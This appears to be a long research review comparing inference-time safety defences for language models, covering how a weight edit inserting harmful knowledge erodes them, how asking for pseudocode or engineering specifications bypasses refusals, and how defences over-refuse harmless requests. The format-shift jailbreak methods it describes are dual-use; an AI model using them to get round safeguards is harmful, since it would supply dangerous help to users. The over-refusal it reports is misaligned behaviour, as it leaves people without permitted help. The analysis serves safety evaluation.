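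But the same gap should also have hurt guided decoding on direct questions, and there its rate fell from 8.85% to 7.71%. Perhaps the edit matters only once the model has begun an answer, and the model seldom begins answering direct questions with the defence running. Fine-tuning the harmful model from the edited version and repeating the test would settle this. Banerjee accepts more generally in his thesis that methods that act while the model writes cannot fully remove failures embedded in its weights.

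The change in the undefended model does not explain the loss either. Its rate of harmful answers on instruction prompts rose by only 1.4 points after the edit, from 608 answers to 618. A rate of almost 90% has little room to rise, so the edit may have weakened refusals in a way that shows only when a defence is applied.

### The rankings change

SafeDecoding beat guided decoding by 10.4 points on the edited model's instruction prompts, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 15.2. A comparison on direct questions alone would have missed this difference, because guided decoding led by only a quarter of a point on the unedited model and by less than half a point on the edited one. On the unedited model, SafeDecoding led by about one point on instruction prompts, and guided decoding led by two and a half on step-by-step prompts. These four smaller gaps are all within the range of chance.

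On instruction prompts, guided decoding was 12 points better than Self-CD before the model was edited, but almost six points worse afterwards. SafeInfer ranked first throughout, but its lead over SafeDecoding on instruction prompts shrank from ten points to less than one after the edit.

SafeDecoding thus looks like the steadier method when someone has altered the model, though this count doesn't include how many harmless requests each defence refuses. It may work less well in other settings. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) reports a test in which SafeDecoding used safety-trained models to guide one trained for helpfulness. The guided model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer, and its safety score on adult content was very low.

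### A weaker defence or a harder task?

The undefended model gave twice as many harmful answers to instruction prompts as to direct questions, so each defence had twice as many to stop. A higher rate of harmful answers with a defence in place therefore does not necessarily mean that the defence worked less well on instruction prompts.

Self-CD is the clearest example of a defence that stayed about as effective while the rate of harmful answers rose. It removed 53.5% of the undefended model's harmful answers on direct questions and 53.6% on instruction prompts. The rate with Self-CD doubled from 20% to 40% only because the undefended model gave harmful answers more often on instruction prompts.

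SafeInfer is less simple, because the answer depends on the measure.

| Setting | Undefended, % | SafeInfer, % | Points removed | Relative reduction | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.00 | 6.14 | 36.9 | 86% | 2.4 |
| Instruction | 86.85 | 16.57 | 70.3 | 81% | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step | 89.14 | 14.85 | 74.3 | 83% | 3.9 |
| Direct, edited | 45.86 | 6.29 | 39.6 | 86% | 2.5 |
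| Instruction, edited | 88.29 | 23.71 | 64.6 | 73% | 3.2 |

The relative reduction is the share of harmful answers that the defence removed. The log-odds of a rate p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is zero at 50% and changes quickly near 0% and 100%, so a drop from 99% to 98% changes it much more than a drop from 51% to 50%.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives a simple example of how such measures can give different results. An outcome rises from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The absolute increase is 5 in both groups, but the relative increase is 100% in the first and about 33% in the second, and both calculations are correct.

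SafeInfer was somewhat weaker on instruction prompts than on direct questions when measured by the share of harmful answers it removed, but a good deal stronger when measured by how much it reduced their log-odds. It left harmful answers at 17% on instruction prompts. Had it been as strong as on direct questions, the figure would have been 12% by the first measure and 36% by the second.

The remaining rate is the figure to use when deciding whether to release a model, because it describes what users would get. But it doesn't separate the defence's effect from the model's own behaviour. If the undefended rate falls for an unrelated reason, the remaining rate will usually fall too, and the defence will seem to have improved.

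The relative reduction is a practical measure because it gives the share of the model's would-be harmful answers that the defence prevented. Its weakness is that comparisons between settings can change if we count safe answers instead of harmful ones. SafeInfer raised the share of safe answers from 57% to 94% on direct questions, a factor of 1.6, and from 13% to 83% on instruction prompts, a factor of more than six. By that measure, the defence did far better on instruction prompts.

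Log-odds give the same result whichever kind of answer one counts, which makes them the fairest way to compare settings with very different starting rates. But when a model is nearly certain about each question, log-odds calculated from the average rate can make a strong defence look weak. Suppose half the questions have a 99% chance of a harmful answer and the other half a 1% chance, for an average of 50%. A defence that lowers the log-odds of every question by 2.4 would leave the first half at 90% and the second near zero. The average would be 45%, which looks like a reduction of only 0.2 in log-odds. *Distributional interaction* adds that odds ratios can mislead about whether two factors interact, depending partly on the starting rate.

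Together, the measures suggest that SafeInfer's two losses have different causes. The loss from asking for a program comes mostly from a harder task, since the undefended rate doubled and SafeInfer removed far more harmful answers than before. The further loss from editing looks like a weaker defence, since the undefended rate hardly moved but the relative reduction fell from 81% to 73%. The log-odds figure also fell, from 3.5 to 3.2, although that drop alone could be chance.

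### Mistral and other models

For Mistral, which has only unedited results, the remaining rate is misleading in the opposite direction.

| Mistral, unedited | Direct | Instruction | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, % | 72.42 | 57.57 | 41.42 |
| Self-CD, % | 63.57 | 55.43 | 40.14 |
| Safety amplification, % | 70.42 | 57.86 | 49.28 |
| Guided decoding, % | 50.57 | 47.85 | 36.28 |
| SafeInfer, % | 48.28 | 46.28 | 34.85 |
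| SafeInfer, points removed | 24.1 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| SafeInfer, relative reduction | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| SafeInfer, reduction in log-odds | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

SafeInfer's protection of Mistral weakened by every measure, and its reduction in the rate of harmful answers shrank from 24 points to seven. The rate with SafeInfer stayed steady and then fell, but this doesn't show that the protection carried over well, because undefended Mistral, unlike Llama-2, gave fewer harmful answers when asked for programs and fewer still when asked for steps.

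The other defences did no better. Self-CD's effect on Mistral's instruction and step-by-step prompts is too small to tell from chance. Safety amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to step-by-step prompts by almost eight percentage points, which is probably a real increase. It also raised Mistral's rate on direct questions from HarmEval, from 35% to 46%, even though the examples it uses came from HarmEval. In SafeInfer, guided decoding more than offset this increase.

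Mistral's weak safety training cannot fully explain these poor results. The conference version of Banerjee and colleagues' paper adds results for Vicuna and for Falcon, another open-weight chat model, on direct questions only. Without a defence, both gave more harmful answers on TechHazardQA than Mistral did.

| Direct questions, TechHazardQA | Undefended, % | SafeInfer, % | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
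| Llama-2 | 43.00 | 6.14 | 86% |
| Vicuna | 80.90 | 12.32 | 85% |
| Falcon | 84.20 | 14.20 | 83% |
| Mistral | 72.42 | 48.28 | 33% |

SafeInfer worked about as well on Vicuna and Falcon as on Llama-2, but less well on Mistral. A defence can therefore work even on a model with a high undefended rate. Such a model may still have a tendency to refuse that is too weak to prevent harmful answers by itself. Mistral may lack even that tendency, or the settings that Banerjee and colleagues chose, such as adding the safety vector at layer 9, may suit it less well. They searched for the best strength of that vector on Llama-2 and do not report a separate search for Mistral.

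### Direct questions from other sets

The other five question sets show how defended and undefended Llama-2 handled direct questions before and after the edit.

| Rate before → after editing, % | DangerousQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | NicheHazardQA | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 12.5 → 8.0 | 20.0 → 13.1 | 49.1 → 24.5 | 31.6 → 43.6 | 21.6 → 18.2 |
| SafeDecoding | 5.0 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 0.8 | 6.4 → 1.0 | 2.8 → 6.3 | 6.0 → 2.2 |
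| Self-CD | 5.5 → 1.0 | 3.3 → 0.2 | 4.2 → 1.2 | 8.8 → 10.6 | 9.5 → 9.1 |
| Safety amplification | 4.0 → 11.0 | 14.6 → 15.0 | 23.6 → 35.5 | 19.9 → 42.6 | 14.6 → 22.7 |
| Guided decoding | 5.5 → 0.5 | 1.9 → 0.4 | 5.5 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 4.6 | 1.8 → 0.9 |
| SafeInfer | 3.0 → 0 | 2.7 → 0 | 3.6 → 0 | 1.9 → 3.2 | 1.1 → 0 |

SafeInfer's zeros on the edited model are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that gives no harmful answers to a small set of 200 questions could still have a true rate as high as about 1.5%. The edit also seems to have made undefended Llama-2 safer on four of these five sets, and its rate on HEx-PHI halved. This is strange for an edit that inserts harmful knowledge, and the decrease on HarmEval is doubtful because the unedited rate is 12.7% in another table. If the edit did not make the model more dangerous on these four sets, low scores there cannot show that a defence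 works against a dangerous edit.

NicheHazardQA is the exception and so the more useful test. The edit raised the undefended rate by 12 points but SafeInfer's by little more than one. Guided decoding and Self-CD also kept the increase to about two points or less, so all three defences prevented most of the damage from the edit on direct questions. SafeDecoding's rate rose by three and a half points but stayed below 7%. Safety amplification did not protect the edited model. Its rate was within a point of the undefended rate on NicheHazardQA and higher than the undefended rate on the other four sets.

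In a separate test on AdvBench and HarmEval, SafeInfer's rates against five automated jailbreak methods were between 0% and 7%, lower than its 17% for plain instruction prompts on TechHazardQA.

### Settings without results

Some of the untested combinations are among those where a defence is most likely to work poorly. Banerjee and colleagues edited only Llama-2, because it was the most competitive of their models. Their results therefore don't show how well SafeInfer would work on an edited version of Mistral, which gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests even before editing.

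They also ran no defence on an edited model with step-by-step prompts, and the existing results do not allow a good guess at how one would perform. On the unedited model, asking for steps reduced guided decoding's rate by 11 points and SafeInfer's by only two, and the edit might change either figure. Vicuna and Falcon have no results for instruction prompts.

Banerjee and colleagues used only one editing method, ROME, on one model, which they considered enough to examine how editing affects safety in general. Their results show that an edit can reduce a defence's protection, but not how large the reduction usually is, because other methods change different weights, or more of them. Testing several edits with each of two or three methods, on both direct questions and instruction prompts, would show whether SafeInfer's seven-point loss is typical.

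## Does a defence recognise harm better, or only refuse more?

When asked for programs, the edited model gave harmful answers about 24% of the time with either SafeDecoding or SafeInfer. But a defence can achieve a low rate by refusing harmless requests too, so similar rates don't make the two equally good. When Banerjee and colleagues gave unedited Llama-2 harmless questions that sound dangerous, it refused about 18% of them with no defence, 20% with SafeInfer and 80% with SafeDecoding.

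A defence that refused every request would look perfectly robust in all six settings, so a claim that protection carries over from one setting to another needs a matching test on harmless requests.

### Harmless questions that sound harmful

Those three figures are results on XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand to test for needless refusals. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, which share vocabulary with harmful requests. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others use figures of speech or ask about video games, definitions or historical events. Another 200 prompts are harmful, most of them made by changing a few words of a safe one. They are included to detect models that do well on the safe prompts by answering everything.

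Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might lecture the user about killing, then give tips for killing time at an airport. With Meta's original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 16%. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also fully complied with most of the harmful ones.

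### What did Banerjee and colleagues count?

Banerjee and colleagues' refusal rates probably measure refusals of harmless questions, although they write that they used XSTest's three categories and counted only "full compliance" as the refusal rate. If the rates measured compliance, SafeDecoding would have raised the share of harmless questions that Llama-2 answered from 17.83% to 80.30%, but they describe SafeDecoding's figure as a large increase in over-refusal. Undefended Mistral, at 5.22%, would also have refused 95% of harmless questions, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that an earlier version refused fewer than 2%.

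The figure is therefore almost certainly a refusal rate, though it is unclear whether it includes partial refusals. It is close to the rates Röttger and colleagues found for the larger Llama-2 without a system prompt, which were 14% for full refusals when people labelled the answers and 16% for full and partial refusals combined when GPT-4 labelled them.

No whole number of refusals out of 250 gives 17.83%, since 44 would be 17.6% and 45 would be 18%. Both 17.83% and Mistral's 5.22% fit a total of 230 (41 and 12 refusals), so the total probably excludes some prompts or answers.

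An independent test also found that SafeDecoding makes the model refuse too many safe prompts, but most of the refusals occurred even without it. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *SCANS*, ran the same small Llama-2 on XSTest and counted answers containing stock refusal phrases as refusals. The model refused 58% of the safe prompts with no defence, 76% with SafeDecoding and 15% with Self-CD. SafeDecoding added 18 percentage points in this test, compared with 62 in the SafeInfer paper.

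The system prompt may explain the different starting points, because 58% is close to the 60% that Röttger and colleagues found with Meta's prompt. If Banerjee and colleagues ran Llama-2 without that prompt, that would also support the earlier guess about why Self-CD looked like a defence.

Cao and colleagues also tried ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Refusals rose from 5% with no defence to 54% with SafeDecoding. Banerjee and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and SafeDecoding raised Llama-2's score on it. SafeDecoding also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only about one point. A model can do well on multiple-choice tests and still refuse to write an answer, so stable scores on them are no evidence that a defended model still answers harmless requests.

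### Separating discriminability from the refusal threshold

Signal detection theory gives a way to combine the two kinds of test. It describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Here the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

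d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d', measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is zero when the model refuses both equally often. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the criterion, c, the refusal threshold. When c is lower, the model refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike.

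The table shows the formulas applied to the SafeInfer paper's results. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest. Every answer that the judge did not label harmful counts as a refusal.

| Model and defence | H, % | FA, % | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, undefended | 80.0 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2, SafeDecoding | 95.1 | 80.3 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama-2, SafeInfer | 97.3 | 20.1 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
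| Mistral, undefended | 35.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral, SafeInfer | 78.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

SafeDecoding lowered Llama-2's threshold for refusing so far that its refusals became a worse indicator of harm than with no defence. SafeInfer also lowered the threshold, but it improved discriminability (d'). If undefended Llama-2 had matched SafeInfer's hit rate only by becoming more cautious, with d' still at 1.8, it would have refused about 57% of the harmless questions instead of 20%.

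These values are only illustrative. An answer that the judge labels harmless may be a refusal, but it may also be a safe answer, a misunderstanding or nonsense, so the hit rates are probably too high. The harmful and harmless requests also come from different sets. XSTest has its own harmful prompts, but the paper gives no results for them.

The undefended hit rate is a bigger worry. The table gives 80%, but Cao and colleagues found that undefended Llama-2 refused all 456 of the AdvBench prompts they tried. If the true figure were 99%, the undefended d' would be about 3.2, higher than SafeInfer's 2.8. SafeInfer's apparent gain in discriminability therefore depends on whether the judge was right about the 20% of undefended answers it did not count as hits.

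The choice of labelling method can change the results a lot, even when the responses are identical. Röttger and colleagues labelled one set of Llama-2 answers in three ways. The resulting refusal rates give a d' of about 3.0 with human labels, 2.3 with a search for stock phrases and 1.8 with GPT-4. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) also reports that two ways of detecting refusals gave different rates for the same responses, and warns that a drop in stock refusal openings can overstate the drop in refusals.

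### SafeDecoding on a newer model

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) test SafeDecoding more cleanly, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each of their three prompt sets contains both harmful and harmless requests, and a panel of three judge models labelled every response. They ran the model at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random and its refusals less reliable. The values of d' and c below are calculated from their results.

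| Prompt set | Defence | Harmful refused, % | Harmless answered, % | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | None | 86.3 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| JailbreakBench | SafeDecoding | 99.7 | 33.9 | 2.3 | −1.6 |
| XSTest | None | 91.3 | 88.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| XSTest | SafeDecoding | 98.1 | 56.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| WildJailbreak | None | 71.9 | 93.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak | SafeDecoding | 93.4 | 70.9 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

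SafeDecoding changed the threshold a lot on JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak but barely changed discriminability. On XSTest, discriminability fell slightly. A test using only harmful requests would show a large improvement on WildJailbreak, from 72% refused to 93%, but would miss the rise in refusals of harmless requests.

On XSTest, the undefended model did better than SafeDecoding when it always picked its most likely next word. It refused 96% of the harmful prompts and answered 92% of the harmless ones. The comparison may be a little unfair to SafeDecoding, because Howard and colleagues had to guide Llama 3.1 with an expert model made for the earlier Llama 3.

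### System prompts mostly move the threshold

A system prompt that tells a model to be careful is the simplest defence. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether such instructions improve a model's judgement or only make it refuse more. They wrote eight families of system prompt. One told the model to answer directly when it could, another to refuse requests that might enable harm, and others to ask for clarification or offer safe alternatives. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity, from a vague statement of the priority to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and worded each level in three ways, for a total of 72 prompts.

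They gave 13 models the same requests under these prompts, then calculated d' and c for each combination of model, family and clarity level. They compared the effects using partial η², the share of the variation a factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

| Factor | Partial η² for c | Partial η² for d' |
|---|---|---|
| Family of system prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.188 | 0.014 |
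| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

The average c was 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Average discriminability (d') differed less between the two groups of prompts, and the direction of the difference varied by model. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, but their effect on d' was small and could be due to chance. Discriminability differed far more between models than between prompts, so choosing a better model would probably help more than rewriting the instructions.

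The results for individual frontier models are much less certain. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 because of the cost. The set that all 13 models shared had 20 safe requests and eight harmful ones, so each harmful request accounts for an eighth of the hit rate. Gemini's d' of 4.1, the highest in the study, therefore doesn't reliably rank it first. The main finding doesn't depend on these three models. Excluding them widened the gap between prompt family's effect on c (0.360) and its effect on d' (0.063).

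Labelling is another weak point. The first judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which saw only the response and sorted it into one of six kinds of behaviour. One person checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 69%, with most disagreements over whether a response counted as safe help. This matters because the calculation treats safe help as a failure to refuse, so a model's d' goes down when it recognises a harmful request and offers a harmless alternative. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore say that d' measures how refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than whether the model can recognise harm.

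### Defences that backfire

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 other defences on six open-weight models. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, blocked more harmful prompts overall than any of the others. On a later version of Mistral 7B, the model accepted 28% of XSTest's harmful prompts without Self-Defend and 1% with it, but full refusals of the safe prompts rose from 0.4% to 80.8%.

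Their results give the following values for Self-Defend and for Intention Analysis, which has the model first work out what the user wants. The false-alarm rates count only full refusals, because the partial-refusal figures seem to include full refusals for some models but not others.

| Model and defence | H, % | FA, % | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, undefended | 92.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
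| Llama 3.1, Intention Analysis | 98.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Self-Defend | 98.5 | 17.2 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| Mistral, undefended | 72.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral, Intention Analysis | 86.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral, Self-Defend | 99.0 | 80.8 | 1.5 | −1.6 |

On Llama 3.1, both defences only had the effect of lowering the refusal threshold. On Mistral, Self-Defend made discriminability much worse. The discriminability value for undefended Mistral is imprecise because its false-alarm rate of 0.4% is one prompt out of 250, but the value would still be well above 1.5 if that rate were ten times as high.

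Self-Defend also made Mistral worse at handling questions that don't sound dangerous. The model fully refused 68% of ordinary user queries, up from 2%, and its accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 55% to 1%.

Another defence, PPL, blocks prompts whose wording is statistically unusual. With PPL, every model refused 43% to 45% of the ordinary queries, but Mistral's acceptance of harmful prompts fell by only half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest simple rules like PPL as the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they add little overhead and leave scores on reasoning tests almost unchanged. That advice is hard to reconcile with the share of ordinary queries refused under PPL.

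Some defences had milder effects, and the effect also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues found that the choice of defence made little difference to over-refusal on Qwen3, a newer model with stronger safety training.

### Harmless requests for a program

Banerjee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, where every prompt is a short question, and only on unedited models. This makes it impossible to calculate d' for any defence on instruction prompts, where the harmful-response rates differ most. They also have no XSTest results for Self-CD, safety amplification or guided decoding.

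SafeInfer blocked about 83% of harmful answers when the request was for a program. If it also refused 5% of harmless requests for a program, its d' would be about 2.6. At 20% its d' would be 1.8, and at 50% only 1.0. SafeDecoding blocked 73% of the harmful answers. If it refused harmless requests for a program as often as it refused XSTest's questions, it would refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

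SafeInfer is particularly worth checking for over-refusal because its demonstrations for safety amplification show the model declining harmful requests for a function, but never helping with a harmless function. The model could have learned to refuse requests for functions in general, which would lower its harmful-response rate on instruction prompts without improving its recognition of harm.

XSTest cannot settle this, because a model's behaviour on questions does not reliably predict its behaviour on code. *PurpCode* (2025) tested several models on XSTest and on 750 harmless requests for code that could be mistaken for cyberattacks. Qwen3-32B answered 94% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 78% of the coding requests, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 89% of the safe prompts and 94% of the coding requests. The same paper introduces XSCode, a set of 589 short coding requests modelled on XSTest, but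 its score also penalises insecure code, so it does not measure refusal alone.

Ordinary programming work is probably too easy a test of whether a defence refuses harmless requests. In *SkillShield* (2026), five existing defences refused none of 731 routine software tasks on safety grounds. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a better test. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. Models refused 12% of these legitimate requests, and 31% of those that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

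The edited model needs the same check. Harmful answers became rarer on four of the six question sets, but this may be only because the edit made Llama-2 quicker to refuse. Running XSTest before and after the edit would have shown whether that was the cause.

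## Why does asking for a program or procedure change the answer?

In the SafeInfer comparison, asking for a program doubled Llama-2's rate of harmful answers even with no defence running. The same research group had shown this effect on a larger scale in an earlier experiment.

### Prose against pseudocode

Banerjee and colleagues built TechHazardQA to test this. They asked four undefended models its questions, about 7,745 on seven topics, and requested the answers once as prose and once as pseudocode. They used three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to work in steps, and a request preceded by sample questions and answers. GPT-4 judged the responses, and three engineering students who checked 30% of them agreed with it in 97.5% of cases.

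On biotechnology questions in the plain style, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave harmful answers 10.5% of the time in prose and 48.7% in pseudocode. The table gives averages over all seven topics.

| Harmful-response rate, % | Plain, prose | Plain, pseudocode | Steps, prose | Steps, pseudocode | Examples, prose | Examples, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 9.7 | 47.1 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 8.5 | 54.7 |
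| Llama-2 7B | 24.1 | 82.6 | 14.6 | 86.9 | 29.3 | 75.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0 | 69.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.3 | 87.2 |

Both Llama-2 models did worse in pseudocode on every topic and in every style, by about 27 points or more. With around a thousand questions per topic, chance cannot explain gaps of that size.

Mistral's results are less clear. In the plain style, its averages for prose and pseudocode are three points apart, and prose was more harmful in four of the seven topics, although the paper's text mentions only two. Asking for steps raised Mistral's rate of harmful pseudocode answers from 63% to 85%, but in the SafeInfer comparison it lowered the rate from 58% to 41%. The results conflict even though both tests used undefended Mistral and questions from TechHazardQA, so the effect of asking this model for steps remains unknown.

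### The model that did worse in prose

Mixtral, a larger model from the company behind Mistral, was less safe in prose than in pseudocode on all seven topics in the plain style. It may have had no safety training. The paper links to "Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1", which is the company's name for the pretrained model. The version with post-training has "Instruct" in its name. A pretrained model hasn't learned refusals that a new format could bypass, so asking it for pseudocode might only make its answers clumsier.

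The links are weak evidence, though. For the 13B Llama-2, the paper links to the chat version, while Banerjee's thesis reports the same results but links to the pretrained version, so at least one of these links is wrong. The model was almost certainly the chat version, because it gave harmful answers to only 10% of prose questions.

Mixtral's results on AdvBench also count against the idea. It gave harmful answers to 29% of requests in prose and 96% in pseudocode, so it seems to have had many refusals that pseudocode could remove. But the AdvBench figures are odd. All four models gave harmful answers to between 22% and 29% of prose requests, whereas their rates on TechHazardQA ranged from 10% to 87%. The pseudocode rates of the two Llama-2 models are also within three percentage points of each other in all 21 comparisons on AdvBench and NicheHazardQA, although they were 35 points apart on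 TechHazardQA in the plain style. Rerunning the experiment with both versions of Mixtral would settle the matter.

On TechHazardQA at least, the gap was largest for the models that refused most often in prose. This is partly because a model that already answers 87% of harmful questions has little room to get worse. The Llama-2 results are therefore the most useful for explaining why safety training fails here, and the Mixtral results are of very little use.

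### What else differed between the prompts

In the prose condition, each question came with an instruction to give only the answer, which might discourage a model from refusing or adding a warning. If so, the prose rates are higher than they would be for the questions alone, and asking for pseudocode has a larger effect than the results show. However, the 7B Llama-2 had a lower rate here (24%) than on the direct questions in the SafeInfer comparison (43%), though the two tests used different versions of the question set.

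The pseudocode condition changed more than the format of the answer. Its prompt turned the question into a task, asked for a function and listed steps for writing it. Any of these could have caused the difference, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Because the "plain" pseudocode prompt already listed steps, the step-by-step version added little.

Some of the gap may come from how GPT-4 judged the answers. It checked them for ethical concerns, as in the SafeInfer comparison, and a function can raise such concerns through its name alone. One of the paper's sample answers, to a question about tampering with genes during cloning, is a function that adds 0.05 to a variable called "dna", which would not help anyone do it.

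Banerjee and colleagues also measured severity with a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like an answer. It gave pseudocode lower scores in nearly every case, including six of the seven topics for Mixtral in the plain style. But a reward model trained on conversations might give a low score to any code that answers a question.

The way answers are judged cannot explain everything, because other researchers have found large effects by counting refusals. Those effects have five main explanations, which overlap. For example, a gap in safety training could cause a model to miss the harm in a request, and the first sign might be that the answer opens with code instead of an apology. Developers need to know which step fails to know what to fix.

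### Dangerous-sounding words

The simplest explanation is that models refuse in response to alarming words, and that turning a question into a programming task dilutes or removes those words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* gives this some support. In its data from the cyber-defence competition, models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as requests without them.

The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but they were different requests that students happened to make, so the ones with alarming words may also have been closer to real attacks. In a better test from the same paper, the researchers reworded requests that mentioned the user's authorisation to leave that out, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The tasks had not changed, so wording clearly mattered, though the words removed were meant to be reassuring.

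The paper also tests how well different features of a request predict refusal. It measures this with the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Security vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while embeddings of the whole request, which capture its meaning, scored 0.827. The paper concludes that refusals depend more on how close a request's meaning is to harmful content than on its keywords.

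That conclusion is too strong. The refusal rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained the alarming words, and a feature that rare cannot predict most refusals, however strongly it affects the requests that have it. The low score shows that keywords caused few of the refusals in this competition, but not that they have little effect when they appear. The models tested also date from 2024.

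In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the keywords and form of requests separately. They wrote each of 104 harmful programming tasks as a request in ordinary language and as an engineering specification, each version with and without explicit risk words. The table shows how often five models refused.

| Refused, % | Qwen2.5-Coder | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
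|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, risk words kept | 100 | 96 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary language, risk words removed | 66 | 50 | 41 | 38 | 55 |
| Specification, risk words kept | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Specification, risk words removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Removing the risk words cut refusals from an average of 94% to 50%. Changing the form while keeping the words cut them to 2%. Refusals therefore depend partly on the risk words, but the absence of those words cannot be the main reason that the specification worked.

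These refusal rates overstate the harm. Of Mistral's 104 responses to specifications without risk words, 53 were broken text and only 47 looked like usable answers. Chen and colleagues also point out that a specification changes the role given to the model, the length of the prompt, the technical detail and the output instructions at once. Their experiment rules out keywords as a full explanation but does not identify which of the other changes matters.

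### Safety training that covers fewer formats

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons that safety training fails. The first, which they called mismatched generalisation, is that pre-training includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training did not cover. When a request relies on one of those abilities, the model can follow it but has not learned to refuse it.

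Their clearest example was a harmful request written in an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read the encoding in pre-training, and it answered encoded requests that it refused in English. They also list unusual output formats, which would include pseudocode. When they tested encoding the request and encoding the answer separately, encoding the request mattered more, although doing both worked best. This is a reason to doubt that the format of the answer alone explains the results on TechHazardQA.

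Banerjee and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may have seen too little harmless pseudocode in training. That seems unlikely, since pre-training data contain a lot of ordinary code. It is more plausible that the models saw too few examples of a model refusing a harmful request for code.

Nobody outside Meta can check whether Llama-2 had such a shortage without seeing the safety data. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that any shortage was only partial, because Llama-2 refused all 104 of their harmful tasks when the prompts asked for a program in ordinary language and kept the risk words. Its safety training therefore still worked when the request was for code. If mismatch is the cause, the unfamiliar part must be something narrower, such as a harmful request laid out like a piece of engineering work, but the explanation is hard to refute if it can always be narrowed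 in this way.

Later papers have mostly restated the idea. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, or fitting the patterns in its examples too closely. It tests this by combining attack techniques that models can resist individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats mismatch as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

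Researchers could test this directly by training a model to refuse harmful requests for pseudocode, then trying it on pseudocode and on a format left out of the training, such as configuration files. If the problem is that safety training covers too few formats, refusals should improve only for pseudocode. Improvement in both formats would suggest that the training had fixed something more general.

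### Following the task or refusing

Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives as a second reason. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would also mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. A request for a function with set stages does this to some extent, because a model that refuses has not followed the instruction to write a function.

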